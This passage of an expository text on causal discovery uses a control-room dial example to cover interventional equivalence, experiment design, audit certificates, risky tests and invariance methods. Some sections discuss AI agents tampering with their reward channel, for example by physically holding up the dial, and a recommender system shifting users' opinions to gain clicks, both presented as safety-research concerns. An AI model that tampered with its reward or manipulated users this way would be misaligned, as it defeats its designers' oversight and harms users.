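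The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any class of events of limited complexity, designers can choose the set of models and the value of β so that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause such an event, though the mentor might. The designers don't have to know in advance which event they are worried about. Holding the dial up by force would be a new event, so a pessimistic enough agent would leave the dial alone until the mentor had forced it. This would be true whether forcing the dial was tampering or a real improvement.

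The results require the true world to be among the models the agent considers, and computing the agent's beliefs exactly is intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier experimental finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The mentor, however, only has to be someone who wouldn't accidentally take a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. This is easier than supervising the agent and vetoing its plans, because a human supervisor might fail to recognise such a sequence.

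## What experiments settle and what they cost

An experiment can rule out some of an agent's remaining models, whereas decision rules help it act on the ones it has. If someone forces the dial up a few dozen times with the valve closed and checks the pressure each time, they can usually tell whether moving the dial changes the pressure. But someone has to choose which variable to force and how often, and has to bear the consequences if the pressure does change.

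### How an intervention splits a Markov equivalence class

Verma and Pearl's test shows whether two graphs can fit the same passive observations. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, extended it to experiments. Since setting a variable cuts the arrows into it, the extended test deletes those arrows from both graphs and compares what remains. Two graphs are equivalent for a list of experiments if and only if

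- they are Markov equivalent to begin with, and
- for every experiment on the list, they still have the same adjacencies after the deletion.

In the gauge graph, forcing the dial deletes both arrows into it, so the dial is no longer adjacent to anything. In the lever graph, the arrow from the dial to the pressure survives, so the adjacencies differ and the experiment separates the two graphs. Setting the valve deletes nothing from either graph, because no arrow points into the valve, so years of working the valve don't help tell the graphs apart.

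The theorem requires that each variable be left alone in at least one experiment. Passive observation meets this requirement for every variable. Someone who has only forced X and seen that Y doesn't respond can't tell whether Y normally causes X or has nothing to do with it.

How much an experiment settles depends on which variable it randomises. Take the chain X → Y → Z, the fork X ← Y → Z and the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z. Randomising Y identifies the true graph in one experiment, because only Z responds in the chain, both X and Z in the fork, and only X in the reversed chain. Randomising X identifies the chain if it is the true graph, but otherwise does not distinguish between the other two.

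Some experiments can't distinguish between the models still under consideration. In *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, Eberhardt (2012) describes someone who knows that either X causes Y or the two are unrelated, and who then randomises Y. This breaks any influence of X on Y, so the variables come out independent either way. Similarly, once the lever model is ruled out, forcing the dial won't change the odds between the gauge and hidden-cause models, however many times it is repeated. Distinguishing those two requires an experiment on the pressure. That experiment can't distinguish the lever model from the hidden-cause model, so separating all three requires both experiments.

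### How many experiments a graph needs

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts the experiments needed to identify any graph over N variables. It assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback, and enough data from each experiment to settle every independence.

An experiment that randomises one of two variables shows whether that variable directly affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether the two are adjacent, and one that randomises both shows nothing about how they are connected. To settle the connection, the experimenter needs one experiment that randomises the first variable but not the second, and another that randomises either neither variable or only the second.

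Randomising one variable at a time takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case. Randomising several at once, independently of each other, takes only log₂ N + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. With eight variables, the experimenter can randomise four of them, then two from each half, then one from each of the four resulting pairs. For any two variables, at least one experiment has then randomised one without the other, and a round of passive observation shows which variables are adjacent. Counting that round, eight variables take four experiments instead of seven, and a thousand take 10 instead of 999.

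Experimenters can often set only a few variables at a time. With N variables and a limit of k per experiment, Eberhardt and colleagues say that (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. This gives seven experiments for 16 variables set four at a time, but six are enough. An experimenter can arrange the variables in a four-by-four grid and randomise each of the first three rows in its own experiment, then do the same for the first three columns. Any two variables differ in their row or their column, so some experiment randomises exactly one of them. They also occupy at most two rows, so at least one experiment randomises neither. A general construction in *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) also gives six for this case.

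These counts apply to someone who starts with no knowledge of the graph, but observational data usually determine part of it. Eberhardt conjectured that someone who already knows the Markov equivalence class needs only log₂ c experiments, rounded up, where c is the size of the largest set of variables in which every pair is joined by an edge of unknown direction. Hauser and Bühlmann proved the conjecture in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (2013).

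For example, suppose a thousand variables form a chain without colliders. The largest such group is a pair, so one experiment that sets every second variable is enough. If the experimenter can set only one variable at a time and has to plan everything in advance, it takes 500 experiments. *New metrics and search algorithms for weighted causal DAGs* (2023) explains that, for every edge, a fixed plan has to include an experiment that sets exactly one end. An experimenter who can choose each experiment after seeing the result of the previous one needs at most nine, because all the arrows point away from a single starting variable, and setting a variable in the middle shows which side the start is on.

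Hidden common causes eliminate most of these reductions in the number of experiments. According to *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023), finding the arrows among N observed variables then takes N experiments, even if the experimenter can set several variables at once. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) reports that the number grows in proportion to N even when there are no hidden causes, if the experimenter can't rule them out. In the control room, for example, experiments on the valve and the dial settle the graph if there is no hidden cause, but allowing for one also requires the experiment on the pressure.

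Cancellations also add work. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a method that learns the graph from experiments alone and replaces the usual faithfulness assumption with a weaker one. The method requires on the order of N² experiments, some of which set every variable but one.

All these counts assume that an experiment can be repeated without limit and so gives a definite answer. In simulations of systems with 30 variables, Hauser and Bühlmann found that well-chosen experiments did no better than random ones when each produced 50 samples, but noticeably better when each produced 5,000. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions*, therefore keep a probability for each way the arrows around the randomised variables could point, and update it with every sample. Their method still assumes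 unlimited passive data and no hidden common causes.

### How many times to push the dial

A single push of the dial is weak evidence of whether the dial is a lever, because a lever fails one time in five and the pressure would be right half the time even if the dial were not a lever. With the valve closed, each push followed by the right pressure multiplies the odds that the dial is a lever by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each push followed by the wrong pressure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

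It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply odds. If the dial is a lever, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

per push. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 requires a rise of ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which takes about 16 pushes. If the dial is a gauge, the odds move the other way by

0.5 × ln(1/1.6) + 0.5 × ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.223

per push, and reaching 20 to 1 against the lever takes about 14. Individual runs vary widely around these figures. Forcing the pressure separates the gauge from the hidden cause at the same rate, because the chances of a raised dial are again 0.8 and 0.5. It takes about 16 trials if the gauge model is true and 14 if the hidden-cause model is. But an agent that could force the pressure to be right would have no further use for the dial or the valve.

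Suppose again that the agent has time to work only the valve or the dial at each decision. If the dial has a probability of 0.5 of being a lever, the agent's best choice without further evidence is to open the valve, which gives the right pressure with probability 0.7. An agent that knew the answer would force the dial if it was a lever, raising that probability to 0.8, and otherwise open the valve. Its average would be 0.75, so knowing the answer adds 0.05 to the probability of getting the right pressure at each later decision. The gain would be only 0.01 for an agent that gave the lever a probability of 0.1, because it would rarely learn anything that changed its choice. The gain peaks at about 0.067 when the lever has a probability of 2/3, where the two acts look equally good.

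Pushing the dial instead of opening the valve loses 0.2 right pressures per push if the dial is a gauge and gains 0.1 if it is a lever. Fourteen pushes on a gauge lose 2.8 right pressures and sixteen on a lever gain 1.6, so the test loses about 0.6 on average. Stopping at odds of 20 to 1 leaves a 1 in 21 chance of error, which reduces the value of the answer from 0.05 to about 0.043 right pressures per decision. The test therefore makes up this loss after about 14 later decisions. An agent with only five decisions left would do better to keep opening the valve.

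A common way to choose between experiments is by how much information they should yield. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (Zemplenyi and Miller, 2021) compares this to Twenty Questions, where the best question divides the remaining possibilities into two equally likely halves. It shows that as an experiment is repeated many times, the information it yields approaches the entropy of its partition of the candidate graphs. This makes experiments easy to compare, but it ignores what the agent will do with the answer. If the gauge and hidden-cause models each have a probability of 0.45 and the lever model has 0.1, forcing the pressure yields 0.99 bits and forcing the dial only 0.47. Yet an agent that can only ever work the valve and the dial has no use for the 0.99 bits, because it should act the same way under the gauge and hidden-cause models.

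### Interventional Separation Selection

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS). It stops once the surviving models agree about every intervention of interest, even if several survive.

1. Collect all the candidate models that fit the records. Each one comes with values for its background variables that explain the case at hand.
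2. Decide which interventions are admissible, and give each one a cost that reflects how far it moves the system from its observed state. Choose a radius R, the highest cost that matters.
3. Find an admissible intervention within R for which two surviving models predict different results. By default, ISS takes the cheapest.
4. Carry it out on the real system, and discard every model that predicted the wrong result.
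5. Repeat until no admissible intervention within R separates any two survivors.

If the true model was among the candidates, ISS never discards it. When the procedure stops, every survivor therefore agrees with the true model about every admissible intervention within R, including untried ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this a certificate. Anyone can check that the survivors agree without knowing which of them is true.

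In a hypothetical control room without noise, the dial and the pressure always match. The dial is down, the pressure is wrong, and changing either one costs 1. With R = 1, ISS might first force the dial up, since only the lever model predicts that this will correct the pressure. If the pressure stays wrong, the gauge and hidden-cause models remain. ISS then forces the pressure if that is admissible. If nobody has the equipment to do so, ISS stops and certifies what both remaining models predict about moving the dial.

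Given n candidates, ISS needs at most n − 1 interventions. If each intervention has only two possible results, no procedure can guarantee a certificate with fewer than log₂ C interventions, where C is the number of groups of models that disagree within R. Finding the cheapest separating intervention can be computationally hard (the decision problem is NP-complete), but it is manageable when each intervention sets only a few variables.

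ISS runs all its interventions on the same case, with the background variables fixed. This suits a neural network, because an auditor can run the network on the same image as often as necessary. In a real control room, the random factors change from one trial to the next, so nobody can repeat a case exactly or determine the counterfactuals that no experiment settles.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any learner that only observes. The learner's error is the share of admissible interventions within R whose results its chosen model gets wrong. The bound depends on δ, the largest share of these interventions on which two models that fit the records disagree. The learner's expected error is at least δ/2 in at least one of the worlds that fit the records, however much more data of the same kind it collects. This is because the learner sees the same data in the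 two worlds those models describe, so it makes the same choice in both, and any model that is close to one of them must be far from the other.

In the noiseless control room, suppose the admissible interventions are forcing the dial up and forcing the pressure right. The gauge and lever models predict different results for both, so δ is 1 and the learner can't guarantee an error below one half. Choosing the hidden-cause model gives an error of exactly one half, because its predictions match the gauge model's for the first intervention and the lever model's for the second.

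### Networks that read colour instead of shape

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested these ideas on image classifiers. Each image shows three handwritten digits in ink ranging from green to red. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit is a pointer, which selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right if it is large. The correct label indicates whether the selected digit is large. In the observed images, large digits are always reddish and small ones greenish, so a network can get every label right by using either shape or colour.

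Standard convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either by changing its colour or by swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits, about as often as colour-based labels would. Training on more images of the same kind hadn't helped, since the figure was already 26% after 300 images. But when one training digit in ten had a random colour, training on 60,000 images reduced the figure to 3%.

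The researchers then used ISS to audit a different set of networks, each with one unit per digit that represents how large the digit seems. The auditor knows how the output depends on those units, but not whether a unit responds to shape, colour or some mixture. The cost of recolouring a digit is the change in hue, on a scale where going from pure green to pure red costs 1. A swap also costs 1.

With a radius of 0.5, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 210 admissible ones, to certify a network's output to within 0.05. Their total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for a procedure that tried interventions at random until the remaining candidate models agreed. The researchers checked the certificates by running every admissible intervention, and found no errors in the 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates. But a radius of 0.5 permits only recolouring,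 so these certificates don't cover swaps. Increasing the radius to 1 raised the average to 37.6 interventions.

### When the true model is not a candidate

The true model was missing from the candidates for about 4% of the images, because the auditor had estimated the limits on the units' values from other digits. ISS still issued certificates for those images, and 12% of those certificates were void, meaning at least one surviving candidate was wrong about an intervention the certificate covered.

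In three further networks, the unit for the pointer digit has no effect on the output, which depends instead on a second, separate reading of the pointer. In every candidate model, however, the output depends on the unit. The certificates were correct when the auditor only edited images, but 97% of the runs at radius 1 ended in a void certificate when the auditor could also set the unit directly. ISS tries only interventions on which the candidates disagree, so it did not test the wrong prediction they all made about the effect of setting the unit.

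The same thing can happen with the dial. Suppose the hidden-cause model is true but the engineers have listed only the gauge and lever models. Forcing the dial eliminates the lever model, and ISS stops because only one model is left. The resulting certificate covers forcing the pressure, which the gauge model gets wrong.

Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend following ISS with a separate round of random interventions. Twenty such checks refuted 69% of the void certificates in the networks with the unused unit. A procedure that chose all its interventions at random rejected the entire list of candidates in 97% of runs, so ISS gains efficiency but misses errors that the candidates share. Random checks also miss rare errors. Twenty checks have a 95% chance of exposing a void certificate only if the surviving candidates are wrong about at least about 14% of the interventions, and rarer errors may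 involve the interventions that matter most.

### When the test is the dangerous act

An experiment can distinguish two models because they predict different results, and often one of those results is worse. Suppose there is now time to operate the valve and the dial together. The table compares three ways of testing whether the dial can be used to control the outcome.

| Test | Chance of right pressure, gauge or hidden cause | Chance of right pressure, lever | Trials to reach 20 to 1 |
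|---|---|---|---|
| Force the dial up, valve closed | 0.50 | 0.80 | 14 to 16 |
| Force the dial up, valve open | 0.70 | 0.86 | 38 to 45 |
| Force the dial down, valve open | 0.70 | 0.33 | 11 |

Forcing the dial down is the fastest test, but it does the most damage. If the dial is a lever, 11 trials of this test produce the right pressure about four fewer times than simply opening the valve would. Forcing the dial up with the valve open takes about four times as long but never makes the pressure worse in any of the three models. Even this test misleads anyone who relies on the dial, so the people in the room have to know about it and measure the pressure some other way.

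Sometimes an agent can't test which model is true without risking harm. Suppose each push has some chance of bursting the pipe under one model but is safe under the other, and the models otherwise make the same predictions. Then the only possible evidence for the safe model is pushing without a burst. To move from even odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the safe model, the agent needs a run of pushes without a burst that has a probability of at most 1/20 under the dangerous model. If the dangerous model is true, the test therefore has at least a 19 in 20 chance of bursting the pipe before the agent reaches those odds. This holds however small the chance of a burst on each push, since a smaller chance only makes the test longer.

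Stopping early reduces the danger but leaves the question open. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) warns, in discussing when to act on an uncertain graph, that seeing no adverse events doesn't prove there is no risk. Fourteen pushes without a burst can distinguish a gauge from a lever, but at the usual 95% confidence level are still compatible with a 19% chance of a burst on each push.

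Safeguards can make a test more dangerous too. Khanzadeh and colleagues construct a system where any one of r causes is enough to produce an effect, and two models disagree only about whether a further hidden cause is also present. Similarly, suppose a plant has three working pumps and a backup of unknown condition. An experiment to find out whether the backup works requires turning off all three pumps, which is disastrous if it doesn't. Inspecting the backup answers the question without an intervention.

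*When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* considers a rule that permits an act only if its benefit is positive in every graph the agent has retained. This rule is very strict when applied to tests. For example, it forbids forcing the dial up with the valve open, because the benefit over opening the valve alone is 0.16 if the dial is a lever but zero if it isn't. The rule counts only the immediate benefit, not the value of what the agent would learn.

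### Small, reversible and simulated tests

Testing with gentler pushes can limit the danger, but it also produces weaker evidence. Suppose that pushing the dial a tenth of the way has a tenth of the effect, so that if the dial is a lever, the chance of the right pressure rises from 0.5 to only 0.53. Telling 0.53 from 0.5 takes about 1,660 trials instead of 16, because the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the effect. If each gentle push also does a tenth of the damage, the whole test does about ten times as much damage as a test with full pushes. Gentle pushes are safer only if the damage shrinks faster than the square of the effect, for instance because a small change in pressure can't burst a pipe. The tester also has to assume that the mechanism works the same way at both scales, since a lever with slack at the start of its travel would look like a gauge when pushed gently.

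The other way to test on a small scale is to push as hard as usual in fewer places. Someone responsible for a thousand control rooms can test just one. The test loses about 2.8 right pressures if the dial is a gauge. At even odds, the answer is worth up to 50 right pressures each time all thousand rooms face the same decision. This assumes that the rooms have the same kind of dial and that a problem in one room doesn't affect the others.

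A tester can undo the damage from a reversible test. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that checks a language-model agent's proposed actions, such as adding a database index or restarting a service, before they run. If the causal graph and the logs together determine an action's effect, the program estimates the effect and allows the action only if a benefit is sufficiently certain. If they don't, the program recommends an experiment, provided that the action is reversible and its cost is below a limit. Otherwise it recommends doing nothing. In a benchmark of 1,890 simulated cases, the program never approved a harmful action, even when hidden causes made harmful actions look beneficial in the logs.

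Rovai's program receives the causal graph and the label "reversible" as inputs, and Rovai says that the program's safety guarantee depends on the graph being correct. The benchmark also specifies which cases allow a safe experiment and supplies the results of an ideal randomised trial. In practice, whether someone can undo an action is itself a causal question, and the surviving models may imply different answers. Letting go of a gauge restores the old reading without changing the pressure. Returning a lever to its position may restore the pressure, but it won't repair a pipe that burst in the meantime. A tester who relies on reversibility has to assume that undoing the action works under every surviving model, and that somebody will notice the problem before the damage becomes permanent.

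Simulated tests carry no physical risk, but a simulator contains its own causal model. Whoever programs the simulated pressure has to decide whether it depends on the dial, and simulated pushes can only reproduce that decision. Fitting the simulator to the control room's records doesn't help, because the records fit all three models. A simulation can show which model is correct only if its builder knows how the parts work, or if the system under test is itself a program. An exact copy of a neural network responds to an edited image just as the original does, but a copy of an agent still needs a simulated world to act in.

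Simulators can still help a tester choose a real test. The tester can build one for each surviving model, run the proposed test in all of them, and reject it if any simulation shows unacceptable damage. Among the three tests in the table, this would rule out forcing the dial down before anyone had touched it. The tester has to assume that at least one of the simulated models is close enough to the truth to reveal the danger.

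## Evidence from timing, design knowledge and changed conditions

An engineer who can't safely push the dial may still be able to work out whether it controls the pressure. Finer records may show which moves first, the plans of the room may show what connects them, and new equipment may affect one but not the other. Under some assumptions, the shape of the random noise also shows which variable causes the other. Each kind of evidence needs an assumption that the engineer can't confirm from the control room's log.

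### Which moved first

The existing log pairs each dial reading with a pressure but doesn't record which changed first. Suppose a new log, with a reading every second, shows that the dial always drops two seconds after the pressure goes wrong. An effect can't come before its cause, so the drop didn't cause the change in pressure, and the lever model is false.

With many variables, a known time order can determine the direction of most edges in a graph. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) gives an example with seven edges. Conditional independences alone determine the direction of two, and sorting the variables into earlier and later groups raises this to six.

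Time order helps less when there may be hidden causes. Bang and Didelez (2025), in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*, use time order only to rule out arrows from later variables to earlier ones. An earlier variable may still cause a later one, or something unseen may cause both. In the control room, an unseen factor could change the pressure after one second and the dial after three, so even a very precise clock cannot rule out the hidden-cause model.

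A log also records when instruments registered changes, which may not be when the changes happened. If the pressure sensor takes five seconds to respond and a gauge takes two, the log will show the gauge moving three seconds before the pressure changes, just as it would show a lever that controlled the pressure.

David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, studied rats with a form of epilepsy in which seizures start in a part of the cortex that handles touch. They recorded the seizures with electrodes and with a scanner that detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood supply. They analysed the scanner data using Granger causality, which measures how much one signal's past improves predictions of another, beyond what the other's own past provides. Using the raw data, this analysis identified a deeper region, the striatum, as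 the source. But the electrodes showed the cortex firing about 10 milliseconds before the striatum. The blood supply to the cortex had responded much more slowly than the supply to the striatum, and once the researchers corrected for this, the analysis also identified the cortex as the source.

Some timing tests remain useful despite uneven delays. *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function* (Novelli, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) shows that such delays needn't create false evidence of an influence. The main condition is roughly that a stable filter using only past and present values could undo the delay. Three realistic models of blood flow meet this condition for a wide range of settings. This is compatible with the result in rats, because David and colleagues compared the strength of influence in each direction, which delays can distort. Novelli and colleagues warn that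 scanning every few seconds can still produce spurious influences between events milliseconds apart.

People can also act in anticipation. Firms may borrow before they expand, so the money supply could grow before income does even if money had no effect on income. The economist James Tobin compared the timing in a model where money causes nothing with the timing in one where it drives the business cycle, and said that leads and lags are "no evidence about causation whatsoever". He was right that coming first doesn't make something a cause, but his statement seems too strong for the dial, where a reliable time order would at least rule out one of the models.

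*Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* adds that money can pass a Granger test even if changing the rule for supplying it would not affect real output, and can fail the test even if changing the rule would affect how much output varies. A lever can also fail the test if an operator moves it to cancel every foreseeable disturbance, because only unforeseeable variation in the pressure then remains, and the lever's past movements don't help to predict that. Hoover, in *The causal direction between money and prices*, concludes that Tobin and his opponent Milton Friedman both implicitly treated causation as a matter of control rather than time order, and someone deciding whether to push the dial also needs to know about control.

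Methods based on timing may perform poorly even with good data. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose workings they understood, to test methods for learning causal graphs. On wind tunnel data, a time series method missed many of the true arrows and did about as well as random guessing, although it was designed for that kind of data.

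### What the builders know

Whoever built the control room knows whether a rod carries movement from the pipe to the dial or from the dial to the pipe. Plans can settle the direction of the causal arrow without any data, if they are complete and the room still matches them. If a cable has since snapped, a device marked as a lever in the plans may now do nothing.

Everitt and colleagues replied that causal relationships often follow from the design of an agent and its objective. In their recommender system example, the designers know that clicks affect reward because they write the program that turns one into the other, and they choose what the system observes. But they can't learn from the program whether posts change users' opinions or whether opinions affect clicks, because these are facts about people.

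The designers can sometimes do without those facts. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. Changes in the user's opinions then cannot affect the reward, however easily posts cause them.

Even so, the model has to predict what the user would click with their original opinions. If it learned from people whose opinions shifted as they read, it may predict more clicks for series of posts that shift opinions, and the system would choose those series. The system would then change the actual user's opinions, even though the diagram correctly shows that the reward doesn't depend on them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

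Design knowledge is better evidence that an arrow exists than that it doesn't, but safety arguments mostly depend on a path being absent. Gamella and colleagues built their own chambers and checked the causal graphs with randomised experiments, yet they warn that a missing arrow doesn't rule out an effect. For example, the air pressure outside the chambers affects every barometer inside.

Hardware plans can also omit arrows that software creates. In the wind tunnel's standard configuration, the user sets the fans' power, which affects the pressure. In another configuration, a program adjusts the fans to keep the pressure constant, so the pressure also affects the fans' power.

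The reply therefore works best for the part of the reward channel inside a computer, where designers can check which variables the program reads. It is weaker for cameras, cables and users, where the agent may also open a path that nobody designed, as when it uses its arm to hold up the dial.

### What stays the same when something changes

Suppose the engineers have lost the plans but have just replaced the pump. With the valve closed, the new pump raises the chance of right pressure from 0.5 to 0.8. The engineers know that the replacement changed only the mechanism that sets the pressure, so they can learn about the dial by comparing its readings before and after.

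In the gauge model, the dial responds to the pressure as it always did, going up with probability 0.8 when the pressure is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. The chance of a raised dial is now

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

In both the lever model and the hidden-cause model, the pressure doesn't affect the dial, which is still up half the time. The new pump, like an experiment on the pressure, therefore distinguishes only the gauge model from the other two. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 45 readings. That is about three times as many trials as forcing the pressure would take, but it doesn't require anyone to intervene.

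Yang and colleagues prove that changes like this one, which modify a mechanism without overriding it, can distinguish the same graphs as forcing the variable would. This requires knowing which mechanism changed and having records from before the change. Suppose one control room has a new pump, another has a new dial, and no records survive from a room with neither. The gauge and lever graphs can then both fit any data from the two rooms, because neither mechanism is known to be the same in each room.

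*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) describes a method that needs less knowledge of what changed. It looks for the direct causes of a target variable using data from several environments, such as the room with the old pump and the room with the new one.

1. For each set of candidate causes, including the empty set, test whether the target depends on that set in the same way in every environment.
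2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that belong to all of those sets.

If the target is the dial and the dial is a gauge, the empty set fails because the dial is now up more often. The set containing only the pressure passes because the dial still responds to the pressure as before, so the method returns the pressure as a cause. If the dial is a lever, the empty set passes and the method returns no causes.

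If the assumptions hold, this caution keeps the chance of reporting any false cause at or below a level the user chooses, such as 5%. In simulations of 100 different settings by Peters and colleagues, their method stayed within this limit, while the error rates of all the methods they compared it with reached 40% or more.

The basic method assumes that no environment changes the target's own mechanism or a hidden cause of the target. Suppose the hidden-cause model is true, and the new pump came with a different water supply that affects the unseen factor. Values 1 to 4 of the factor now have a total probability of 0.64, value 5 has 0.16, value 6 has 0.04, and values 7 to 10 together have 0.16. The pressure is then right 80% of the time and the dial is up 68% of the time. The dial is still up in 80% of cases with right pressure and 20% of cases with wrong pressure, so the method would identify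 the pressure as a cause of the dial, just as it would if the dial were a gauge.

A lever could produce the same records if the new pump also shook the dial. The dial would have to be up 68% of the time, and the pressure would have to be right in 94% of those cases and in half of the others. This explanation requires two mechanisms to change, so an engineer who knew that only one had changed could reject it, even without knowing which one. But a change in the water supply would affect only the unseen factor, so to reject that explanation, the engineer has to know that the pump acted on the pressure directly.

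If the target's mechanism may have changed in a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set that passes in all but a few. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) notes that the tests cover only the environments in the data, and that finding all the causes usually requires very many environments or further assumptions. Before the engineers replaced the pump, every set would have passed, and the method would have identified no causes.

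The approach can work on real equipment if the environments vary enough. In the light tunnel, Gamella and colleagues predicted a sensor's reading from other variables. A model that used only the reading's causes, the red, green and blue settings of the light source, was the most stable across environments. Models with extra variables predicted better under the original conditions but worse when those variables were changed. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) reports success in a harder test on the same kind of equipment, identifying the five causes of an infrared reading from 11 candidates using 20 environments.

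### The shape of the noise

Sometimes the original readings are enough to determine an arrow's direction, but they have to be more precise than "up" and "down". Suppose the log records the exact pressure X and the dial's exact position Y, each measured from its average.

Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, assume that each variable is a linear function of its causes plus a random disturbance. They also assume that the disturbances are independent, which excludes hidden common causes, and that none has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Under these assumptions, known as LiNGAM, observational data determine the whole graph. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) shows that the result still holds if one disturbance is Gaussian.

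For example, suppose the dial shows Y = X + E, where X is the pressure and E is the gauge's error. X and E are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Subtracting X from Y leaves E, which varies by the same amount at every pressure.

Now treat the dial as a lever and predict X from Y. The best linear prediction is Y/2, which leaves the residual

X − Y/2 = (X − E)/2.

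When Y is 0, this residual can be anywhere between −1 and 1. When Y is 1.8, X and E must both be at least 0.8, so the residual lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The residual's range therefore depends on Y. If Y were a linear lever with independent noise, the range would be the same at every position, so only the gauge model fits.

If X and E were Gaussian, the residual would have the same distribution at every dial position, and the lever model would fit equally well. This happens only with Gaussian noise because, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that measuring correlation isn't enough to determine direction, because the residuals of a linear fit are uncorrelated with the predictor in either direction. It also warns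 that noise close to Gaussian may give little information about direction in a limited sample.

The method can't reliably distinguish a gauge from the hidden-cause model. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that the standard test for two variables generally can't find the causal direction when noise affects both.

A shared factor can mislead the method even if it doesn't push either variable up or down. Mesters, Ribot and colleagues (2026), in *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity*, give an example that would fit a control room with calm and rough days. X and E are again uniform, but both have a variance of 0.1 on calm days and 1.9 on rough days, which are equally common. One measure of the remaining dependence is the absolute covariance between the squares of the predictor and the residual. In the true direction it is 0.81, because the pressure and the gauge's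 error both vary more on rough days. In the wrong direction it is only 0.28, because the rough days partly cancel the dependence that the uniform shape creates. A method that picks the direction with less dependence will therefore wrongly identify the gauge as a way to control the pressure, even with unlimited data.

Some dependence remains in both directions here, so a test of fit could indicate that neither model is right. Shimizu and colleagues recommend such tests, but say that observational data can never completely confirm the assumptions.

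Violating a method's assumptions doesn't always ruin its results. LiNGAM assumes independent disturbances, and in the simulations by Peters and colleagues, combining data from different environments made them dependent. LiNGAM was still best at finding the exact set of causes in 54 of the 100 settings, compared with 23 for invariant prediction.

Mesters and colleagues propose a method that allows the sizes of the disturbances to be related, as long as earlier disturbances don't help predict the expected value of later ones. In simulations with up to six variables, it did about as well as a standard LiNGAM method when the disturbances were independent, and better when they weren't. But it still assumes linear effects and uncorrelated disturbances, so it can also go wrong if an unseen factor moves both the dial and the pressure.

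## Why acting can leave a wrong causal model in place

An agent's beliefs determine what it does, and therefore which evidence it gets. It can collect new evidence every day without ever learning whether the dial is a gauge or a lever. Suppose again that there is time for only one act. An agent that is sure the dial is a gauge will always open the valve, so it will never find out if the dial is really a lever.

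### Beliefs that an agent's own choices protect

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) formalize such cases in *Unintended Consequences*. A single, fixed causal model governs the world, and the agent assigns a probability to each model it considers possible. In each period, the background variables are drawn from a distribution the agent knows. The agent then chooses an action, which consists of an intervention and a list of variables to observe afterwards.

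After each observation, the agent drops every model that couldn't have produced it and reweights the rest by Bayes' rule. Sometimes this eliminates every model the agent believed in, and Bayes' rule is then undefined. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a conditional probability system, which supplies a fallback distribution for each set of models that might remain. The agent acts as if its current beliefs covered every possibility until something happens that they rule out, so it doesn't plan for these fallbacks.

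The agent values an action for its immediate utility and for how much the resulting information will improve later choices. A steady state is a belief and an action such that

- the action has the highest value given the belief, and
- no result that the true model can produce changes the probabilities the agent gives to the models.

The agent then repeats the action for ever.

Two of the paper's examples show how differently false beliefs can fare. In the first, a British governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. His model omits the possibility that people will breed cobras to collect the money. In the second, members of a fictional tribe perform a ritual every morning because they believe the sun won't rise without it. The table uses assumed utilities of 10 for a sunrise and -1 for performing the ritual, which are consistent with the utilities in the paper.

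| Action | Utility the agent expects | Utility the agent would get |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the bounty | −1 | −5 |
| Pay no bounty | −2 | −2 |
| Perform the ritual | 9 | 9 |
| Skip the ritual | 0 | 10 |

The governor's model is wrong about the effect of the bounty. Acting on it, he pays the bounty and soon sees more snakes than the model allows, so he falls back on the true model and withdraws the bounty. The tribe's model is wrong only about what would happen if the tribe skipped the ritual. Because the tribe believes the model, it never skips the ritual and sees the sun rise each day as predicted, so it is in a steady state.

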